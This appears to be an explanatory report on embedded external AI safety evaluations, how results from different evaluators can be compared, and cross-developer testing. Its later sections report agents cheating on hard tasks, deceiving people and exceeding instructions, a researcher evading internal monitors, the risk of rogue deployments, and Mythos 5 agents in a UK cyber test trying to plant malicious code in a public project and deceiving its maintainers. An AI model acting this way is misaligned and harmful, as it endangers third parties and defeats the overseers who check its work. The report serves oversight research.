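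Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's four assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual researchers. It also cites a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, where the company concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

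OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to more employees. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI offers assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo can examine the results of training runs and send questions to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That is much of what Apollo asked for in July.

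Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but he concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. Based on the published terms, he is right. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The agreements could still become a step towards meeting the pledge, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

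Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to what Altman described, but METR has no access to model architecture, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, chooses its own evaluators. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had only recently become more open.

### Seven questions to settle beforehand

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for a developer and an evaluator to answer before an embedded assessment begins. They focus on risks from a company's internal use of AI, such as agents that write its code or run its experiments.

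| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | At least all three |
| How should they gather information? | Through technical systems, staff and documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work; the developer explains any refusal |
| How long should the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously; flexible, repeated reviews only as a stopgap |
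| When should it take place? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should govern it? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protections | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, the fact that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
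| Who should hear about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, a government | A named senior employee, then the board; later also a government, if the company does not act |

Continuous assessment is the most demanding of these recommendations. A company may change its models, tools and permissions every few weeks, so a six-week review can be out of date soon after publication. An evaluator who stays on after the review can also check whether a promised fix works. Of the arrangements described above, only METR's at Anthropic appears to be open-ended.

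The agreements at OpenAI provide better ways to report serious concerns. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. This gives people outside management a chance to act on evidence the public can't see, though the committee is still part of OpenAI.

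Charnock and colleagues also propose that the developer publish a response saying which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing models. Without a published response, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the findings had influenced those decisions.

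Evaluators have begun to set their own conditions. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible. Transluce will use the Forum's published standard, AEF-1, to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If every evaluator did the same, a network could tell whether evaluators who found nothing at a company had enough access to look properly.

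### Trade secrets, lawsuits and too few people

Developers fear that evaluators will carry valuable knowledge to competitors. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as the design of an algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy. Evaluators can remember the design of an algorithm, so the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it.

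Charnock and colleagues suggest adding a period after the assessment during which the evaluator may not join a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. They argue that, with a strict enough rule, an evaluator could pose less risk than an ordinary employee who is free to leave for a rival. Such a rule is a good answer to the fear of defecting staff, but it wouldn't stop an evaluator that works inside several developers from being influenced by what it has learned at each.

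METR is now in that position at Anthropic and OpenAI. It could notice that both companies have the same dangerous weakness, which is the kind of problem a monitoring network is meant to detect. But its confidentiality agreements may prevent it from telling either company about the other, and none of the terms described above provides for sharing findings between developers.

Legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator's notes might later become evidence in a lawsuit. A federal court ordered the American bank Capital One, for example, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites evaluators creates records that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues think that developers mostly have to accept this risk, because the purpose of an assessment is to uncover problems. They suggest that an evaluator promise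 to tell the developer about any legal demand for its records, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

They also mention letting a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This would make developers more willing to accept assessments, but a company would be most likely to withdraw when the findings were worst.

The shortage of people is the most serious of the three objections. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag. Anthropic compares METR's role with that of bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR's researchers have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. Krell expects them to find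 real problems in the areas they reach and to miss whatever they don't have time for.

Experience at OpenAI supports him. Mother Jones reports that during the six-day visit, the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and rapidly rising computing costs are also putting pressure on evaluators.

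Evaluators can make the work manageable by testing specific claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to support: that training did not encourage a model to undermine its developer, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring its reasoning would have noticed. Six people can make progress on four claims in four months. But they would be less likely to find problems that nobody had thought to make a claim about, which are the kind Charnock and colleagues hope embedded evaluators will find.

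Standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company would save some time. Charnock and colleagues still expect that evaluators may have to take staff away from research and pre-release testing, although growing demand may eventually increase the number of qualified people. Until then, closer scrutiny of one or two developers may mean less testing of the others.

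## How can results from different evaluators be compared?

Two evaluators can have equal access to the same model and still report very different scores. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

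The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

News reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much difference this could make. The two settings retain reasoning and condense conversations. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol, but a network that recorded only the headline figures would have attributed part of the harness's effect to the model.

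Results also depend on how evaluators score attempts in which the model cheats. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. Neither rule is obviously right, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Two evaluators with the same transcripts but different rules could therefore disagree by a factor of more than twenty.

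A network needs results from the same harness and scoring rule to see how much a new model has improved on the last one. But it needs results from the best available harness to judge what an attacker could do, since an attacker would use that too. Evaluators should ideally report both kinds of result.

### Common software and complete records

Shared test software removes some accidental differences between evaluations. Evaluators can use Inspect, a program from UK AISI, or Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, to send questions to a model, handle errors and log the results. Evaluators who use the same program can read each other's transcripts without learning a new format. But two people using Inspect can still give a model different instructions, time limits and numbers of attempts, so anyone comparing their scores needs a record of these choices. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*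 now distinguishes between two harnesses, the software that runs a model through a test.

The main effort to agree on such records comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, explain how they elicited the model's performance and give enough detail for others to repeat the work, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. A strict template would make results easier to combine, but one designed for multiple-choice tests would omit much of what matters in a study of how a model helps people.

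### Why some questions stay secret

Evaluators withhold some questions from developers to avoid contamination, which happens when a test's questions end up in a model's training data. *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, warns that training on a test's format may also raise a model's score. It suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private.

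An evaluator could also publish some tasks and keep others of the same difficulty private. If a model does much better on the published tasks, contamination is a likely explanation. The private tasks tend not to stay secret, though, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there.

Even a secret test stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter, which leaves almost no room for a later model to show improvement. Evaluators then have to write harder tests, and they can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

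Another reason to keep tests of dangerous capabilities secret is that a detailed set of questions and answers about growing a pathogen could help someone grow one. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal by Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold hazardous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets, along with what they learn about defeating safeguards. This is sensible, but withholding the datasets makes it hard for outsiders to judge the quality of the questions and prevents other evaluators from repeating the test.

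### Linking two tests through a reference model

Evaluators who can't show each other their questions can still compare results if they both test the same reference model. The mathematics comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who have taken different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

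In the simplest version, each model has an ability *a*, each test has a difficulty *d*, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *d*))).

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 27% of the time when it is one unit lower. Evaluators can also calculate the gap between ability *a* and difficulty *d* from a success rate *p*, because *a* − *d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

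Suppose three evaluators with different secret tests all examine a reference model and a new model. The figures in brackets are the values of *a* − *d*.

| Evaluator | Reference model | New model | Gain in percentage points | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (0.0) | 73% (+1.0) | 23 | 1.0 |
| B | 27% (−1.0) | 50% (0.0) | 23 | 1.0 |
| C | 95% (+2.9) | 98% (+3.9) | 3 | 1.0 |

Without the reference model, A and B would seem to disagree, since A reports 73% for the new model and B reports only 50%. The reference model's scores show that B's test is one unit harder. When each evaluator subtracts the reference model's result from the new model's, the difficulty cancels out:

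(*a*<sub>new</sub> − *d*) − (*a*<sub>ref</sub> − *d*) = *a*<sub>new</sub> − *a*<sub>ref</sub>.

A, B and C have therefore all measured a gain of about one unit, although C's gain appears as only three percentage points because its test is nearly saturated.

Small tests make the comparison much less certain. If each test has 100 independent tasks of equal difficulty, the 95% range for A's or B's gain is roughly 0.4 to 1.6 units. For C it is about −0.7 to 2.7 units, so C couldn't rule out that the new model was no better than the reference model.

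The method also depends on the harness helping or hindering both models equally. A harness that discards reasoning between requests may hurt a model that relies heavily on its earlier reasoning more than one that doesn't, and the subtraction won't remove that difference. Contamination causes a similar problem. Suppose the new model had memorised the answers to a fifth of A's questions, and the reference model dated from before A wrote them. The new model's score would rise from 73% to 78%, and its gain would appear to be 1.3 units instead of one.

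An open-weight model is a good reference because every evaluator can keep an identical copy, whereas a developer may update or withdraw a model it hosts itself. But *Best Practice* warns that companies hosting the same model may run versions with materially different capabilities, for instance by storing its parameters less precisely. Evaluators would therefore have to agree on how to run the reference model as well as which one to use. They would also need to replace it before it began failing almost every task on newer tests. They could run the old and new reference models side by side for a time to keep the scale continuous.

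### From two tests to forty-one

Some tests separate strong and weak models more sharply than others. The simplest formula assumes they all do so equally, but the Epoch Capabilities Index accounts for the difference by multiplying *a* − *d* by a slope specific to each test. Epoch AI gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4 on its scale. WeirdML, which covers machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

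An evaluator who applied the simplest formula to these scores would calculate a gain of 0.8 units from one test and 2.0 from the other, although the model's improvement was the same. Evaluators can't detect this problem with a single reference model because it provides only one point on each test's curve. A network should therefore choose at least two reference models of known, different abilities, which would be enough to calculate each test's slope. The slope is the difference between the two models' values of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) divided by the difference between their abilities.

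Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended this approach to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test, but models with scores on several tests link those tests together, much as a reference model would. A computer program starts with the same ability for every model and the same difficulty and slope for every test, predicts the scores, and adjusts these values until the predictions fit the real scores as closely as possible.

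The fit leaves the scale undetermined. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at zero and its slope at one. The current index instead sets two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150. It uses 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index now also uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because evaluators can learn little about ability from scores outside those limits, as C's results show.

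Some evidence suggests that the scale measures something real. In the 2025 paper, a model's ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The median for individual tests with enough data was 62%.

But some of the scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, so the index cannot correct for every error in the original tests. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the organisation reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. It also notes that a model's score can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new data about other models. A network that used such an index to trigger action would need to record which edition it used, because a model might cross a threshold without anyone retesting it.

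### Dangerous skills on a single scale

Two models with the same general ability can have very different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

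This is a serious limitation for a network looking for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a new model is no better than its predecessor on 40 tests but three units better on one cyberattack test. If every test had equal weight, its average would rise by less than a tenth of a unit. Anyone watching only the average would probably miss the change, even though a three-unit gain could take a model from succeeding at one attack in five to five in six.

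One response is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the single scale with four skills. Ho and colleagues also suggest applying their method to a chosen group of tests, so a network could build one scale for cyber-offence and another for biology. Getting enough data is difficult because each scale needs several tests run on many of the same models, but tests of dangerous skills are often secret and evaluators may run them on only a few models. Shared reference models would help more here than in mathematics or programming, where public scores are plentiful.

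Even with separate scales, evaluators would still need to link scores to real harm. A developer can't tell from a one-unit gain whether a model can now break into a defended network. To find out, evaluators have to look at which tasks the model completed and how closely those tasks resemble an attack. A general index is better for choosing which models to test more closely than for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

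### The three joint exercises

The government institutes have tried to align their testing methods in three published exercises. Each aimed to improve those methods rather than to judge whether a model was safe, and the third used unnamed models.

| Exercise | Models tested | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore; the United States alone for the 14 languages |
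| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; only Mistral Large for cybersecurity | Safety questions in ten languages; two sets of cybersecurity tasks | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two models acting as agents | About 1,500 tasks across nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
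| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two open models acting as agents | 119 hacking exercises | United Kingdom, Australia and the EU AI Office |

The first exercise is the most informative about comparability because three institutes ran the same tests separately. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute measured Llama's score at 89.9%, the United Kingdom's at 94.8% and the United States' at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how they extracted the model's final answer and how long they let it reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

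On the scale used above, that correction is about one unit, as large as the new model's gain in the worked example. A network that had compared Singapore's result for one model with America's result for another could easily have mistaken the software fault for an increase in capability. The institutes found the fault only because they had tested the same model and shared their records with one another.

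They also tested reading comprehension with SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the text doesn't answer. The scores were 73.3 for the United Kingdom, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. The American score was higher because that team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving its instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. No team had made a mistake, so elicitation can make this much difference even on an old and probably saturated test.

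For the February 2025 exercise, the institutes agreed beforehand on the instructions for the cybersecurity tests, which shortened the review afterwards. In the language tests, an AI model graded the answers and people fluent in each language then checked the grades. The automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially those such as Telugu and Farsi, for which there may be less training data. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) adds that the reviewers needed more detailed grading rules, because people fluent in the same language could interpret an answer differently.

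Grading became harder still in July 2025, when the institutes tested agents, because graders had to examine each step an agent took as well as its final answer. The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI graders disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages. With this much disagreement, evaluators could not use automated grades alone to tell whether one agent was slightly safer than another.

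In the cybersecurity part of *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the institutes first ran both models with the same settings, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of test had the largest effect. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's. The full report identifies the affected model as Model E, but UK AISI's summary identifies it as Model F, so anyone reusing the result should check the data.

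The institutes may have found smaller effects than Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores would suggest because they made only minor changes and tested only two models, both of which did poorly on the harder set of exercises. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, changed what a much stronger model could retain throughout a long task. UK AISI cautions that larger changes or more capable models might produce different results.

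The institutes also noticed that scores depended on how they counted successes. On the easier set of 79 exercises, one model solved 39 and the other 45 in some of their ten attempts but not all. An evaluator who counts an exercise as solved after one success will report a much higher score than one who averages all ten attempts. The higher score may be more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the average to a business that needs reliable results.

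The later exercises relied more on common settings and on a few institutes to run the models. This saved work, but an error in the shared setup could affect everyone's results, and fewer people could notice it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote fraud tasks and graded answers in Kiswahili, but the public record doesn't show it running a model in any exercise. The record doesn't show Canada running one either, so national income alone doesn't explain the pattern. Either country may have chosen its role.

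Automated grading of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the grading tools, though they don't claim that the division of work caused the problem. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Besides being fairer, this would make results easier to compare, because it would provide more separate runs like those that exposed the error in 2024.

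### What the July 2026 guidance covers

*Best Practice* gives independent evaluators advice that doesn't bind anyone, including the institutes that wrote it. Its main recommendation on comparability is that evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, with the same criteria and graders. They may vary how they obtain those answers. This helps when the aim is to discover what each model can do at its best, because instructions that suit one model may hold back another.

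The document also advises evaluators not to tune their instructions on the questions they will use for the final score. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for initial exploration, then using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. These proportions are only a starting point, and they would make the result of a small test imprecise. With 25 questions left for the final score, a model that scored 50% would have a 95% range of roughly 30% to 70%. The document acknowledges this problem and says the number of questions usually matters more than the percentage.

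Evaluators should also keep complete transcripts and record the model's version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the test code, relevant settings and whether safeguards were on. They should repeat each question several times, report the uncertainty and compare automated grades with human ones on a sample. To catch a faulty copy of a model, they should check early results against published scores and investigate large differences. If Singapore had done this in 2024, it might have found its error before comparing results with others.

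Much of what a monitoring network would need is outside the document's scope. It covers automated tests of models, but not agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. Many of its recommendations would still be useful for testing agents, but it would not have settled the disagreement over Astra or Sol. For example, it recommends that evaluators look for cheating but does not specify how to count it.

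The paper also leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should put first, whether cheaper versions of tests are good enough, and how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when the model doesn't mention it. On the first question, France's AI evaluation institute has since proposed starting with the decision that the results will inform, running a light test, and going deeper only if it finds something. That would save effort, but a light test with poor elicitation could miss a dangerous capability.

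The members plan to work next on guidance for agents. They could usefully add a rule for reporting cheating, such as publishing the score under each way of counting it, and name two reference models for every evaluator to use. The July document recommends human or AI baselines but doesn't name a common model. Three institutes tested one open model together in about two months in 2024, so agreeing on two reference models shouldn't be difficult.

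## What has testing several developers side by side found?

In their joint exercises, government institutes compared testing methods, usually on one or two models. Few exercises have compared how dangerous different developers' models might be, and an early one had no independent evaluator.

### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other, and both published their findings on 27 August. The tests mostly measured how the models tended to behave rather than the limits of their abilities. For example, they checked whether a model would help a simulated user with a harmful request.

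Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it agreed too readily with the user. Neither company could have learned that they shared this problem by testing only its own models. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more mistakes.

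But each company had developed its tests on its own models, so a rival's model might do badly because the test suited it poorly. The companies also tested only models already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, nearly three weeks before the findings appeared, so part of the comparison was out of date when published. In October, Anthropic released an automated testing tool called Petri and used it on 14 models from several companies. That made it easier for others to compare released models, but not models companies were still using privately.

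### Inside four companies at once

METR examined those private models in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) suggests that the main motive would be mundane. For example, an agent that has used up its computing budget might take more computing power to finish its task.

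METR divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that internal agents plausibly had enough of each to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

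To assess agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse when they had to plan strategically, stay hidden or anticipate an opponent. In one example from 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing in any of four runs.

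The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR gathered these incidents from published documents, private company reports and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

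Companies usually publish much lower rates of cheating, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. An evaluator can therefore learn more by giving every model the same very hard task than by collecting each company's published figure. The 44 incidents can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many tasks the agents attempted. A company that looks harder for incidents will also have more to report, as with reports of harm from medicines.

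METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to gain lasting power. The motive it identified was therefore narrower than the phrase "rogue deployment" might suggest.

METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers, working inside Anthropic, acted as a hostile model and got past the monitors with modest effort, though current models would have found this much harder. He compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading oversight, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. He estimated that a model that repeatedly tried to evade oversight would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

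According to 80,000 Hours, METR found that agents could start a minimal rogue deployment at all four companies it studied. That makes a shared cause more likely, such as rewarding models for appearing to finish a task. If METR had studied only Anthropic, readers might have blamed that company's training or security.

The evidence was uneven, though, because METR had a researcher inside only one company and relied on the other three for information about their monitoring. Its later pilot with Redwood Research at OpenAI also found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Because the results at two companies were similar, weak monitoring looks less like a problem specific to Anthropic. Evaluators would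 need to inspect Google and Meta in a comparable way to know whether they have the same problem.

METR also gave up some frankness to get four companies to take part. By its own judgement, none of the redactions was important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Companies removed several interesting supporting details without a note to readers. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

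METR has been blunter when reviewing one company's work than in the four-company report, where it avoided comparing the participants. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had already published its argument, which gave METR something specific to criticise.

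### From four companies to one

METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October, but the assessment METR carried out in those months covered only Anthropic and addressed a different question. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says this assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. The table's details of the second exercise come from the Infobae article and from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length.

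| | February to March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment and keep it going? | How much faster is the company improving its models, and how much of the change is due to AI? |
| Main evidence | METR's tests of internal models; information on how companies used and monitored them | Scores of unreleased models; data on training and computing power; staff surveys; about 15 interviews |
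| Redactions | METR noted only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions | METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it |
| Conclusion | Small deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | Progress about twice as fast as before, possibly 1.3 or 3 times |

METR compared Anthropic's progress in October 2026 with its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

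Some of the evidence was weak. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them. Speeding up individuals also does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

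The redactions were much more serious than in the spring. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

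That is a good reason to withhold a research method, but a weaker one to withhold evidence that would reveal only how fast the company is moving. It is somewhat reassuring that METR reached conclusions Anthropic might not have welcomed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of an August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration under way at the time.

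The exercise included only Anthropic, so nobody could tell how far the finding applied to other companies. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later speedup look larger. Internal records from OpenAI or Google would help test this. A slow period at Anthropic alone would be an unlikely explanation if every company had sped up at about the same time. If only Anthropic had sped up, evaluators could ask what it was doing differently.

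Published scores are a poor substitute for those records. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration became clear only after METR included newer internal models. The second exercise therefore went deeper than the first on a question where evidence from several developers would have been especially useful.

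### The UK institute's 122 runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared agents from different developers more directly, though it had set out to compare two practice networks for hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which agents using seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

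On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped the runs within about an hour. In ten runs, agents had taken unauthorised actions outside the test, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

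The institute counted 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine affected runs must have involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The raw count of 17 actions to two is a bad basis for ranking the models because many of the 17 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The number of affected runs, which split nine to one, is a better measure. If the two models were equally likely to overstep and the runs were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

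But the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. If three of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have stayed within bounds without this material, chance would produce a split as uneven as six to one about 12% of the time, too often to rule chance out. The institute had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it had to exceed the test's scope to succeed. The comparison is fair only if that mistake affected both models equally.

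The two models also did different things. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), four Mythos 5 runs included the same kind of action as the single Sol run. That is four runs in 43 against one in 35, a difference that could easily be chance. Mythos 5 differed from Sol in its sustained deception of real people, most of which came from one agent.

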